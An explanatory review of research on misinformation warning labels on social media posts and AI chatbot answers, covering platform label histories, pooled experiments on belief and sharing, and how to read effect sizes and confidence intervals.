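# Warning labels on social media posts and on AI answers: what they change in users' behaviour

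## What warning labels are and how their effects are measured

A warning label is a notice that the content it is attached to may be false, misleading or unreliable. Social media platforms put these labels on posts, and AI companies put them on answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT. The content stays available, and users decide what to do with it. In *Americans’ Perspectives on Online Media Warning Labels*, Straub and Spradling (2022) present labels as a compromise between filtering content, which conflicts with free expression, and leaving users unprotected from people who set out to deceive them. They compare the labels with nutrition panels on food and warnings on cigarettes.

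A label's effect is harder to establish than its purpose. A reader may come to doubt a labelled post and share it anyway. Someone may know that chatbots make mistakes and still not check the answer they are given.

The term "warning label" is also used for health warnings about using a platform as a whole. In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, called for warning labels on social media about harm to adolescents' mental health. Such labels don't assess the accuracy of individual posts, and the evidence on them is a separate subject.

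### Kinds of label

A fact-check label appears on a post that a person or group has checked and judged false or misleading. Nieman Lab's *Facebook is just gonna come out and start calling fake news fake* (2019) records an early Facebook label that read "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, leaves the judgment to outside organisations. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, these organisations can rate a post False, Altered, Partly False or Missing Context, and each of these ratings adds a notice to the post. Software then copies the notice to identical and nearly identical posts, but generally not to posts that make the same claim in other words, so a user can see the same false claim with a label on one post and without a label on another.

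Crowd-written notes, which come from users, appear on Meta's apps under the heading "People added a community note", as Social Media Today reported. A note goes public only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, a note doesn't have to check a fact and can instead give background information, a tip or an insight. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that notes around the US midterm elections often did something other than check a fact.

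Some labels cover the content until the user clicks. Instagram's version, introduced in 2019, displayed the words "False Information" and offered the choices "See Post" and "See Why" (ITP Live, 2019). A line under a photo can give the same fact-checker's verdict, but a screen over the photo also adds an extra tap, so a fall in viewing may be due as much to the tap as to the words.

An AI-made label indicates that somebody used AI to produce or alter the content. Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label in 2024 and changed the wording to "AI info" within months. Such a label does not show whether the content is true, since an AI-made image can illustrate a real event and a genuine photograph can have a false caption. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* treats AI use and falsehood separately. The rating Altered covers AI-made media that could mislead people, unless it already has one of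 Meta's AI labels. If the media contains a false claim, the rating False applies.

Chatbots mostly use standing warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which appear with every answer. Because the wording never changes, these warnings don't help users tell good answers from bad ones. A targeted warning would appear only with answers, or parts of answers, that are likely to be wrong.

### From "disputed" flags to community notes

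Facebook announced its first fact-check labels in December 2016, a month after a US presidential election in which false news stories had spread widely on the site. In the design that Mosseri (2016) described in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*, users would report suspicious stories and outside fact-checkers would examine them. Any story the fact-checkers found fake would get a "disputed" flag with a link to the explanation, and anyone about to share it would see a further warning. Morris (2017) reported in *Facebook ‘Disputed News’ Tag Goes Live* that the flags reached users in March 2017.

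Facebook's disputed flags lasted until December 2017, when the company replaced them with Related Articles, links to other reporting on the same story. In *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, Lyons (2017) defended the change by citing academic research which suggested that a strong image such as a red flag could entrench the beliefs it was supposed to weaken, known as a backfire effect. Lyons also reported that, in the company's own tests, people shared a false story less when it appeared with Related Articles than when it appeared with the flag. The announcement gave no figures, and a difference in shares is not evidence that flags entrench beliefs.

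Less than two years later, Facebook went back to blunt labels. *Helping to Protect the 2020 US Elections* (Rosen, Harbath and colleagues, 2019) announced notices placed over false and partly false photos and videos, and a pop-up for people about to share such posts on Instagram.

Twitter, now X, began labelling posts on a large scale in 2020. It started with doctored images and in May added claims about the coronavirus, which it sorted into misleading, disputed and unverified, according to DW. It also hid some potentially harmful tweets about the virus behind a warning (Michigan Public, 2020). Later in May, it labelled two tweets in which President Trump attacked postal voting. The label read "Get the facts about mail-in ballots", and Poynter (2020) reported the objection that a reader who did not click could take it as a warning about the ballots.

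In the two weeks around the November election, Twitter labelled about 300,000 tweets, 0.2% of all tweets about the vote. Rappler's *Twitter says it flagged 300,000 ‘misleading’ election tweets* reports that the company covered 456 of them with a warning and restricted what users could do with them, including liking them. In 2021 Twitter began to let users write and rate corrections themselves, in a programme it first called Birdwatch and later Community Notes.

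Meta followed on January 7, 2025, when it announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, according to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. New fact-check labels stopped appearing in the United States that April.

### Labels in use in late 2026

The label that Facebook and Instagram users see now depends on their country. As of September 2026, Meta publishes community notes only in the United States. It is testing them in sixteen Latin American countries, where people can sign up as contributors but no notes appear yet. Meta will keep its fact-checkers there until it is confident that notes work. In other countries, the fact-checking programme continues unchanged. The Oversight Board (2026) has urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

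*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites Meta's count of more than 200 million people in the US who saw a note in July 2026. But Meta's US notes system covers different posts from the old one. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US fact-checkers had examined since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% for the notes programme on X.

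On X, notes remain the main label for misleading posts, and X says contributors can leave them on any post. The crowd no longer writes all of them. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the share of notes written by AI systems and lists the publication's finding that eight bots accounted for half. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the six AI writers that dominate the programme belong to X itself. People still rate the notes. X is also testing software that detects and labels posts that may come from AI, as Hutchinson (2026) describes in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*.

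### Belief, intention and behaviour

In a typical experiment on belief, researchers show participants headlines, put labels on some of them at random, and ask how accurate each headline is. Many of these experiments also ask whether participants would like, comment on or share the post, which measures engagement intention. Measuring observed engagement, or what users do on a platform, requires records of their behaviour. In other studies, researchers question participants again days or weeks later to see whether the warning still affects their judgment. For AI answers, researchers measure reliance (whether the user lets the answer affect a decision) and verification (whether the user first checks the answer against another source).

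None of these outcomes can be used to measure another. People share posts for many reasons besides believing them. Quartz reported in 2020 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended leaving false posts up with a warning by saying that people share them to condemn them. A label will not change the beliefs of someone who shares a post to mock it. A label can also keep a user from sharing a post they still believe, because sharing something with "False Information" written across it is embarrassing.

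Stated intentions are an unreliable guide to behaviour because a survey makes people attend to every headline and their answers have no consequences. On a real feed, they may scroll past the label. Even a clear change in behaviour may not reflect a change in thinking. Before the 2020 election, Twitter prompted people who were about to retweet a post to add a comment, hoping they would share more thoughtfully. Twitter (2020) found that 45% of the additional comments were a single word. The prompt applied to all retweets and did not warn about any particular post, but the result shows that counting actions can reveal little about the thought behind them.

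Total share counts in platform records also cannot separate a label's effect on people who see a post from the effect of fewer people seeing it. When fact-checkers rate a post False, Meta labels it and sharply reduces the number of people who see it. Lyons put the usual loss of traffic for a demoted article at 80%. Twitter's recommendation systems also held back labelled tweets in 2020, according to Poynter (2020). Meta's community notes avoid this problem because the company does not limit the reach of posts that have them.

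A warning's effect can also fade over time. A reader may remember a claim after forgetting the warning, and false information can keep shaping people's judgments even when they remember that someone corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. After reading a warning about a chatbot, a user may trust it less in general but still follow its next answer, because checking takes time.

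Straub and Spradling surveyed about 550 Americans in October 2021 on their views of warning labels. A survey of this kind can show whether people want labels, but not how labels affect them.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose 1,000 people see a false post without a label and another 1,000 see it with one. If 30% of the first group and 24% of the second say they would share it, the label has lowered sharing by 6 percentage points, or by 20% in relative terms, because 6 is a fifth of 30. Both figures are correct, so a headline writer can use either, though 20% sounds like a larger effect.

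Relative changes also don't show how common an action was beforehand. During Twitter's prompt, retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets (retweets with a comment added) rose by 26%, yet the two together fell by 20%. These figures are consistent only if quote tweets were rare before the prompt, at about one for every fifteen retweets, so their increase offset little of the fall in retweets.

Many studies use ratings instead of yes-or-no answers and report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If ratings of a headline's accuracy on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a label lowers the average from 3.5 to 3.2, the effect is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2 standard deviations. With the usual bell-shaped spread of answers, about 58% of people who did not see the label would rate the headline above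 3.2, the average for those who did. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies with different scales, but it doesn't show whether a change matters in practice.

Another measure is discernment, the gap between how people treat true content and how they treat false content. If a warning cuts belief in false headlines from 40% to 30% and belief in true ones from 70% to 60%, people have become more suspicious. But the gap is still 30 points, so they are no better at telling true from false.

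Every such estimate comes from a sample, so careful researchers report it with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. They usually calculate the interval by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the 6-point fall in sharing, the interval runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a fall of 2.1. With only 100 people in each group, it would run from a fall of 18.3 points to a rise of 6.3. Researchers would report the smaller study's result as "no significant effect", but that would not show that the label did nothing.

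The mistake is easiest to make when hardly anyone would have shared the post in the first place. A rate cannot drop below zero, so a label has little room to lower it. This is a floor effect. In the invented examples below, each group again has 1,000 people:

| Would share without label | Would share with label | Change in percentage points | Relative change | 95% confidence interval, in points |
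|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | −6 | −20% | −9.9 to −2.1 |
| 30% | 15% | −15 | −50% | −18.6 to −11.4 |
| 2% | 1% | −1 | −50% | −2.1 to +0.1 |

The last two rows both show sharing falling by half, but the result in the last row is also consistent with the label having no effect.

A label also looks more effective than it is when few people would have opened the content anyway. Facebook's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (2020) reported that the company had put warnings on about 40 million posts about COVID-19 in March 2020, and that people who saw a warning did not go on to view the content 95% of the time. David Rand, a misinformation researcher then at MIT, objected in Quartz that people click on very little in a Facebook feed anyway, so a 5% viewing rate is not necessarily a success. His objection applies more to links than to photos. Everyone who scrolled past a false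 photo would have seen it if no warning had covered it, so 5% would be a steep drop. But few people would have opened a link to a false article even without a warning, so 5% might be no drop at all.

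## How fact-check labels lower belief and willingness to share

In survey experiments, people who see a fact-check label on a false headline usually believe it less than people who see the headline without a label, and they say they are less likely to share it. The effect is moderate and appears even among people who distrust fact-checkers. Researchers are less sure why it happens.

### How a label might work

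The simplest explanation is that readers see fact-checkers' verdict that a story is false, accept it and no longer want to share the story. If so, sharing should fall because belief falls, and labels should have little effect on readers who don't trust the fact-checkers.

A label may also lead readers to reconsider their first reaction to a post. People scroll quickly and react to many headlines without asking whether they are true. *Belief in False Information* (2026), a review of why people accept false claims, calls this reconsideration a "cognitive pause". If readers then judge the post for themselves, the source of the warning shouldn't matter much, and a reminder without a verdict should also work.

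Another possible explanation is that people worry about their reputation. Someone who still believes a labelled story may not want friends to see them share it. Sharing would then fall more than belief, and it would fall most on public profiles.

These explanations can all be true at once, and few experiments try to separate them. There is good evidence that drawing people's attention to accuracy, without giving a verdict on any post, can be enough to change what they say they would share. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel, Rathje and colleagues pooled 21 experiments on such prompts, with 27,828 participants. The researchers included people who disagreed about whether the prompts work for conservatives, so they analysed the data in 70 different ways. The prompts improved sharing discernment in every analysis. A label could therefore work on people who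 don't accept its verdict, though this doesn't prove that labels do work that way.

An early experiment suggests instead that labels work through what readers learn. *Cleaning Up Social Media* (Mena, 2019) tested 501 Facebook users from across the political spectrum, using false stories based on real Facebook content, according to Social Media Today. Warning labels made participants less willing to share the stories, which Mena attributes to a loss of credibility. But Mena could randomly assign only the labels, not how credible participants found the stories. Participants' ratings of credibility and willingness to share may both have fallen for another reason, such as a wish to give the right answer.

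Hackley (2019), in a summary also titled *Cleaning Up Social Media*, points out that the labels worked even without a more accurate article beside the false one. Mena's result suggests that a flag can work alone, but it doesn't show whether a flag works better than the Related Articles that replaced it on Facebook.

### Twenty-one experiments on labels

The best estimate of the average effect comes from Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. They pooled 21 experiments (separate from the 21 on accuracy prompts) with 14,133 participants in the United States. Ten experiments measured belief and eleven measured willingness to share. Separating the two is useful because asking people whether a post is accurate prompts them to think about accuracy, which could affect their willingness to share it.

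Martel and Rand ran the experiments in 2021 and 2022, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Sixteen of the experiments recruited participants through eight online services, so the results don't depend on one pool of survey-takers. Each participant saw 12, 24 or 36 headlines, some true and some false, with a balance between stories that favoured Democrats and stories that favoured Republicans. A randomly chosen control group saw no labels, while the other participants saw labels like Facebook's on most of the false headlines.

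On average, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Both figures are relative, so if 40 in 100 people would believe a false headline without a label, about 29 would still believe it with one.

Labels could also work on average but fail among the people most likely to see false news. In the United States, conservatives see and share more false news and trust fact-checkers less. Martel and Rand therefore developed an eight-question measure of trust in fact-checkers and first tested it on 1,000 people. Republicans reported less trust than Democrats. The gap was wider among people who knew more about news production, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills, so ignorance of how the news works does not explain Republicans' distrust well.

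Among participants with the least trust in fact-checkers, labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. In MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), Rand said the team saw no evidence of a backfire effect, even among participants furthest to the political right.

Distrust of fact-checkers weakened the labels' effect on belief more than their effect on sharing. Among the most distrustful people, labels reduced belief by less than half as much as they did on average, and sharing by about two-thirds as much. An earlier version of the analysis, in Martel's 2023 thesis *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, similarly found that trust changed how much labels affected belief, but found no evidence that it changed their effect on sharing. Concern for reputation would explain this, since someone who rejects a fact-checker's verdict can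 still expect friends to accept it. The comparison is rough because different experiments measured belief and sharing.

Martel and Rand list several possible explanations, including reputation, and the pooled results fit any of them. A label may lead readers who distrust fact-checkers to notice other signs that a story is false. Some people may trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. Others may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly because politicians on their side do.

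Results from other teams vary much more. The International Panel on the Information Environment, in *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), combined 18 studies of labels, nearly all American. Labels improved people's judgment of false content by an average of about 0.72 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.38 to 1.05), but individual results ranged from 0.09 to 2.88, so the average is a poor guide to any particular label. For labels on political posts, the better figure to use is the average for political content, 0.35, on which the studies agreed more closely.

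### Wording and visibility

Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that a label's effect depends on how platforms implement it and on the content it accompanies. The effect also varies among readers, but labels generally work across political parties and other demographic groups.

Among label design choices, wording has the clearest evidence. In an experiment in May 2017, while Facebook was still using its disputed flag, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020, *Real Solutions for Fake News?*) showed 2,561 people nine political headlines, six of them false. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" on four of the false headlines, and others saw "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Without a tag, an average of 29% of participants rated a false headline as somewhat or very accurate,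 compared with 19% with "Disputed" and 16% with "Rated false".

The difference between the two tags is small but unlikely to be due to chance. "Disputed" can suggest that the facts are still unsettled, or that the platform doesn't fully endorse the fact-check. Facebook's original "Disputed" wording lowered belief, but a plainer verdict would probably have lowered it a little more.

Neither tag measurably reduced willingness to share the headlines, which conflicts with Mena's result and the pooled analysis. A single experiment can easily miss a modest effect on sharing when few people want to share the headlines anyway, so the pooled figure deserves more weight.

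The percentages also depend heavily on how studies score belief. The "Rated false" label cut the share of people who accepted a headline by 45%, from 29% to 16%. But when the same answers were averaged on the four-point accuracy scale, the rating fell by only 17%, from 1.96 to 1.62. Martel and Rand's 27.6% therefore can't be compared directly with a percentage from a study that scored answers differently.

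There is less evidence on the wording "may be false". In *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024), participants read that a computer program would give its main reason for thinking that a post "may be false". The experiment compared different reasons but did not compare "may be false" with a firm verdict. Clayton and colleagues' result suggests that hedging weakens a label, but readers may respond differently to "may be false", which implies uncertainty, than to "disputed", which implies disagreement.

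A label also has to be visible to work. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, a 2022 experiment with 2,555 Americans, compared a blue fact-check label below the tweet with a small grey tag under the account name that identified the account as state-affiliated media. Twitter used both designs at the time. The fact-check label lowered the average accuracy rating of false tweets from 1.92 to 1.73 on a four-point scale. The grey tag had no measurable effect.

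About 52% of participants who saw the fact-check label correctly remembered it afterwards, compared with 15% to 31% for the grey tags. Poor visibility probably explains part of the grey tags' failure. But the grey tags also differ from the fact-check label in content, because they identify a source as state-affiliated media. A state broadcaster can publish true stories, and a third of participants said they trusted state-affiliated media at least moderately.

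### Who issues the warning

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, compared warnings from four sources in an experiment with 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users. Participants saw eight posts on various topics. In the warning groups, all four false posts had labels, which named fact-checkers, other users, the platform or an AI tool as the source. Horne scored trust and willingness to share from −1 to +1 and estimated these falls compared with a group that saw no labels:

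| Source of the warning | Fall in trust | Fall in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Other users | 0.12 | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Platform | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The AI warning had the largest effect on trust, but no source was reliably better than another once Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. In an earlier experiment by Yaqub and colleagues (2020), which Horne cites, fact-checkers' warnings discouraged sharing the most and AI warnings the least. Horne's participants answered in May 2023, and opinions of AI may have changed since. It is safer to conclude that the presence of a warning matters more than the source it is attributed to.

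The falls in sharing were small partly because willingness to share was already near the bottom of the scale. Horne added up each participant's answers on the four false posts, so totals could range from −4 to +4. When the posts carried no warning, the average was −3.26.

The source of the warning mattered for some readers. Among participants with low trust in news organisations, the AI warning lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for fact-checkers' warnings, and the platform's warning had no significant effect. Participants with more trust in news organisations responded about equally to all four sources. The differences in the low-trust group support the idea that readers take in the verdict, because the effect of a second look would not depend on who prompted it.

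The false posts that people trusted most without a warning were still the ones they trusted most with one. Readers seem to have weighed the warning against how plausible the post looked to them.

Explaining why a post is misleading may raise trust in a fact-check more than changing who issues it. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated their trust in different fact-checks, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Unexplained flags averaged 0.59 when they came from experts and 0.57 when they came from the community. Community notes that explained why a post was misleading averaged 0.63. However, a fact-check that readers trust more won't necessarily change more minds about the post.

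### Political fit

Clayton and colleagues tested labels on false headlines for and against Donald Trump, and found no consistent sign that people ignore labels on stories that suit their politics. In the one case where political fit made a clear difference, "Rated false" tags on anti-Trump headlines lowered belief more among people who disapproved of Trump, the group those headlines suited. Trump's supporters trusted fact-checkers much less, which may explain why the tags did less to change their minds. The researchers also suggest that few participants already knew the headlines. People may resist labels more when the labels contradict a story they have believed for years.

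A label's effect seems to depend more on the reader's party than on whether a particular story suits that party. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites survey experiments in which labels from Facebook and Twitter had less effect on Republicans, but it concludes that people across the parties generally responded in the right direction. In Horne's study, the platform's warning moved conservatives less than half as much as liberals, but the formal test for an effect of politics was not significant. In the survey behind *Journalistic Interventions Matter*, Republicans rated every type of label as less effective than Democrats did, though Martel and Rand's results show that people can respond to labels they have little faith in.

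### Warnings without a fact-checker's verdict

Warnings can discourage sharing without labelling a post false. Jose, Geeng and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Label?*, added indicators to posts that used propaganda techniques, such as faulty reasoning and appeals to emotion. The 1,187 participants were 2.4 times less likely to say they would share posts with the indicators, and the effect varied with their politics. The practical effect depends on how many would have shared the posts without the indicators. Since a true post can also use propaganda, the indicators must have influenced people through something other than a verdict on the facts. They may have made readers reconsider the argument or feel embarrassed to share the post.

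Lazard, Lake and colleagues (2026), in *Intervening and reducing sharing of false cancer treatments on social media*, tested warnings that came from other users. They showed 1,051 American adults two posts on an invented platform, Invibe. One promoted the fruit soursop as a cure for cancer, and the other claimed that vegetables such as garlic and leeks had cured a woman whose breast cancer had spread. About half the participants saw a notice on each post with the number of people who had flagged it as "false and potentially harmful". These participants had also read that Invibe would take down any post for review once enough people flagged it.

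The notices reduced the proportion of participants who would share at least one of the posts through some channel from 32% to 17%. Average willingness to share fell by 0.38 standard deviations, and willingness to like the posts fell by about as much. Participants who saw that 47 or 48 people had flagged a post were not measurably more willing to flag it themselves than those who saw that 7 or 8 had.

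Participants' reasons for sharing suggest that the notices did more than correct a belief. The proportion who would share a post because it was believable fell from 19% to 12%, and the proportion who would share it because it might give hope to someone with cancer fell from 27% to 15%. People who share a false cure are often trying to help, and a warning that the post could harm patients is directly relevant to that motive. But participants who saw a notice also saw the removal policy and an invitation to report the post, so the trial can't isolate the notice's effect.

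Lazard and colleagues also asked where people would share the posts, which partly tests the reputation explanation. The percentage who would repost on a public profile fell most in absolute terms, from 25% to 13%, compared with 16% to 10% for text messages and 7% to 4% for email. The relative falls were about 45% for public profiles, 42% for text messages and 52% for email, though the email figure rests on few people. These results give little sign that people held back mainly because a wide audience would see the posts, but they may still have cared what one friend would think of a text message.

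### From survey answers to real feeds

Nearly all of this evidence on sharing comes from people saying what they would share. Some may give the answer they think the researchers want, or one that makes them look responsible. Mena's participants thought other people were more likely than they were to share false news, so some of them must have misjudged themselves or others.

Clayton and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that participants answered to please researchers, but they cite earlier work that found this to be rare in survey experiments. In an earlier experiment on a simulated platform, Lazard and colleagues found that what people said about sharing and flagging cancer misinformation was consistent with what they then did, though they concede that behaviour on existing platforms may differ. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), people on a simulated platform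 also know that they are in an experiment.

A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Participants with only that motive would have had little reason to respond more to "Rated false" than to "Disputed", or to ignore a platform's warning because they distrusted the news media. It is therefore fairly certain that labels lower belief and willingness to share, but much less certain by how much they do so on a real feed.

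The experiments also label far more of the false content than platforms do. Horne labelled every false post, Clayton and colleagues labelled four of six, and Martel and Rand labelled most of them. On Instagram in the United States, Indicator found corrective notes on very few of the posts that fact-checkers had examined. Participants in the experiments, who see many labels in a few minutes, may give them unusual attention.

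Even if each label works as well on a platform as in a survey, low coverage limits the total effect. Suppose a label lowers belief in a false post by 27.6%, and one false post in ten has a label. If all the posts are equally believable and equally widely seen, overall belief in false posts falls by less than 3%. The fall would be smaller if the labels also made the unlabelled posts seem truer, which is known as the implied truth effect.

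## Whether labels affect liking, commenting and sharing differently

A label that stops people sharing a false post may not stop them liking it or commenting on it. Likes can spread the post, because platforms use them to choose which posts to recommend to other people. Likes can also make the post more convincing, since some users take a high count as a sign that a post is reliable.

Warnings reduced both likes and shares in the larger experiments and in a test on TikTok, where shares fell by more than likes. The often-repeated finding that labels reduce sharing but not liking comes from one small experiment, which had too little data to support it.

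### The experiment behind the claim

For *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, Gionnieve Lim and Simon Perrault recruited 200 American social media users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They aimed for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Participants imagined browsing a feed in which a computer program looked for suspicious posts. They saw four false political headlines, such as one about Republicans wanting to raise the voting age to 28. Two, chosen at random, had the label "This post may be false". Participants could press any combination of like, comment and share, or none of them.

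Each of the 200 people saw two posts with the label and two without, so the results rest on about 400 views of each kind:

| Action | Without label | With label | Change in points | p-value | Rough 95% confidence interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 7.5% (30 views) | 8.0% (32 views) | +0.5 | .24 | −3.2 to +4.2 |
| Comment | 25% (100 views) | 20% (80 views) | −5 | .032 | −10.8 to +0.8 |
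| Share | 3.8% (15 views) | 2.5% (10 views) | −1.3 | .077 | −3.7 to +1.2 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below .05. The p-values are Lim and Perrault's, while the counts and intervals are calculated from their percentages. The intervals are rough because the calculation assumes that every view came from a different person. Comparing each person's responses with and without the label could give narrower intervals, which is why the interval for commenting can include zero even though Lim and Perrault's test was significant.

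Only the fall in commenting meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. In their results, Lim and Perrault write that labels "seemed to dampen" sharing. In the abstract and conclusion, they state outright that labels suppressed commenting and sharing but not liking, which is a firmer finding than the experiment produced.

### What the numbers can support

In Lim and Perrault's experiment, labelled posts were shared 10 times in 400 views, compared with 15 times for unlabelled posts. A label may well cut sharing by a third, as these counts suggest, and Martel and Rand's pooled experiments found a fall of about a quarter. But the difference in Lim and Perrault's experiment, taken alone, could be due to chance.

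The result for liking is just as uncertain. Participants liked few posts even without the label, so there was little room for a fall. If the label had deterred a quarter of the people who would have liked a post, the count would have dropped from 30 to 22 or 23, or about 2 percentage points. An experiment of this size would usually miss that. The rough interval includes a fall of 3.2 points, which is more than 40% of all likes. The data are therefore compatible with labels reducing liking by as much as they reduce sharing. Sharing was even rarer than liking, so its result is fragile too.

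Even a significant fall in sharing would not have shown that labels reduce sharing but not liking. To show that, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly. Suppose a larger experiment found that a label lowered sharing by 5 points, with an interval from −9 to −1, and liking by 4 points, with an interval from −9 to +1. Only the fall in sharing would be significant, yet the two effects would be nearly the same size.

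A test of interaction would check whether the label affected sharing and liking differently. For each of the 200 participants, the researchers would subtract the number of unlabelled posts shared from the number of labelled posts shared, do the same for likes, and subtract one result from the other. If the confidence interval around the average of these differences excluded zero, that would be good evidence that the effects differed. Lim and Perrault tested each action separately and did not report this comparison. A rough calculation from the counts gives a difference of about 1.8 points between the effects, with an interval from −2.7 to +6.2, so there is no good evidence that they differed.

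The result of the test also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or in relative terms. If a label halves both a 20% like rate and a 4% share rate, liking falls by 10 points and sharing by 2, but the relative effect is the same. A claim that labels work better on one action than another should hold on both scales or come with a reason for preferring one.

The result for commenting, the strongest of the three, is also tentative. If a label has no effect and researchers run three independent tests at the .05 threshold, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will be significant by luck. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .017 here, and the p-value for commenting is above that.

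### A label that went with more sharing

In the second part of the experiment, Lim and Perrault told participants that the program would now give its main reason for suspecting a post. Participants saw twelve more posts, six of them false and labelled, and six true and unlabelled. The labels gave one of three reasons, and the researchers compared them with the plain label from the first part:

| Message of the label | Like | Comment | Share |
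|---|---|---|---|
| This post may be false | 8.0% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Users have reported many similar posts as false | 8.0% | 20% | 4.3% |
| Users have reported many of this account's other posts as false | 6.2% | 21% | 4.5% |
| Many shares are spreading this post widely and very quickly | 8.5% | 21% | 7.5% |

Participants shared posts with the message about fast spreading three times as often as posts with the plain label (about 30 shares against 10). The effect came mostly from posts that suited their politics. When the label mentioned fast spreading, they shared 11% of those posts and 4.5% of posts that favoured the other party. Lim and Perrault suggest that people may associate fast spreading with breaking news and want to join in. This message is also the only one of the four without the word "false".

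Participants always saw the plain label first, in a short feed without any true posts, so the order or the mix of posts could explain part of the gap between it and the labels that gave a reason. Comparing the three reasons with each other is more reliable, because participants saw them in the same feed and in random order. In that comparison, participants still shared significantly more when they saw the message about fast spreading than when they saw either of the others.

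The second part had no unlabelled false posts, so nobody can tell whether the message raised sharing or only failed to lower it. Either way, platforms would do better to leave a post's popularity out of warnings. The result also undermines the general claim that labels reduce sharing. The fall that people cite came from only one wording, and Lim and Perrault observe that the labels with reasons seemed to encourage sharing.

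### Why people like, comment and share

Although the experiment was weak, there are good reasons to expect labels to affect liking, commenting and sharing differently. Moravec, Kim and Dennis, in *Appealing to Sense and Sensibility*, argue that a like is mostly a quick emotional response, that a comment takes more thought, and that sharing involves both emotion and thought. A like takes one tap and can mean that the user agrees, sympathises with the poster, or finds the post funny. Someone may like a friend's post about a supposed cancer cure to show support, and a notice that the cure is false gives them little reason to withhold it.

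When users share a claim, their own audience sees it under their name. If labels work mainly by making users worry about their reputation, they should reduce sharing more than liking.

But people don't always share with much care. Moravec and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which 59% of retweets of articles came from people who had not clicked on the link. Lim and Perrault describe sharing as low-effort, since people can pass on a labelled post as a warning to friends with a few taps. They think commenting takes more effort, which people won't make for a post that is probably false. With so many possible motives, it is easy to explain almost any pattern of results afterwards. Lim and Perrault accept that their explanation is a conjecture, and they call for researchers to ask people whether they are responding to the post or to the label.

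Comments are the hardest of the three to interpret. Gruzd, Mai and Soares, in *To Share or Not to Share*, gave 1,500 Canadian Facebook users a simulated feed that included false claims about the war in Ukraine. Most of the comments participants left were sarcastic or tried to refute a claim. The researchers therefore excluded comments, along with the laughing "Haha" reaction, from their measure of support for the false posts. If a label reduces commenting, it may be removing rebuttals that would have helped other readers. Lim and Perrault recorded only whether people pressed the comment button, so the fall they found, from 25% to 20%, could be good or bad.

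How public a like is also depends on the platform. Until June 2024, X users could see which posts other people had liked, so liking and reposting differed less in exposure than the reputation explanation assumes. X then limited this, and now only the person who wrote a post can see who liked it, though everyone can see the total. Users therefore have little reason to worry about what their followers will think when they like a labelled post, but their reposts are as public as before.

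X made likes private in June 2024, which offers a way to test whether labels deter people by threatening their reputation. If they do, labels on X should have reduced likes less after the change than before it, while their effect on reposts should have stayed about the same. If labels reduced likes just as much after the change, reputation can't be the main reason people withhold likes. Experiments on simulated feeds are poorly suited to this question because participants have no real followers and have to imagine being judged.

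### A reminder that changed sharing but not liking

An experiment on accuracy prompts gives better evidence that liking and sharing can respond differently. In *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders*, Bhardwaj, Martel and Rand (2023) tested 1,524 American social media users on a simulated feed of 12 false news headlines, 12 true ones and 48 social posts, half of them political, like those people see from friends.

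Participants in two of the three groups rated the accuracy of one news headline before they saw the feed. One of these groups also saw purple borders around the news posts. The control group did not rate a headline or see the borders. All participants could scroll freely and like or share any post, or do both.

With the two prompted groups combined, the prompt widened the gap between sharing of true and false news by 1.8 percentage points (p = .009). In relative terms, sharing of false news fell by 3.5% and sharing of true news rose by 5.5%. The gap for liking did not measurably change (−0.2 points, p = .66). In the group that saw the prompt without borders, the gap in sharing widened by 1.7 points (p = .05), mainly because sharing of false news fell by 8.8%.

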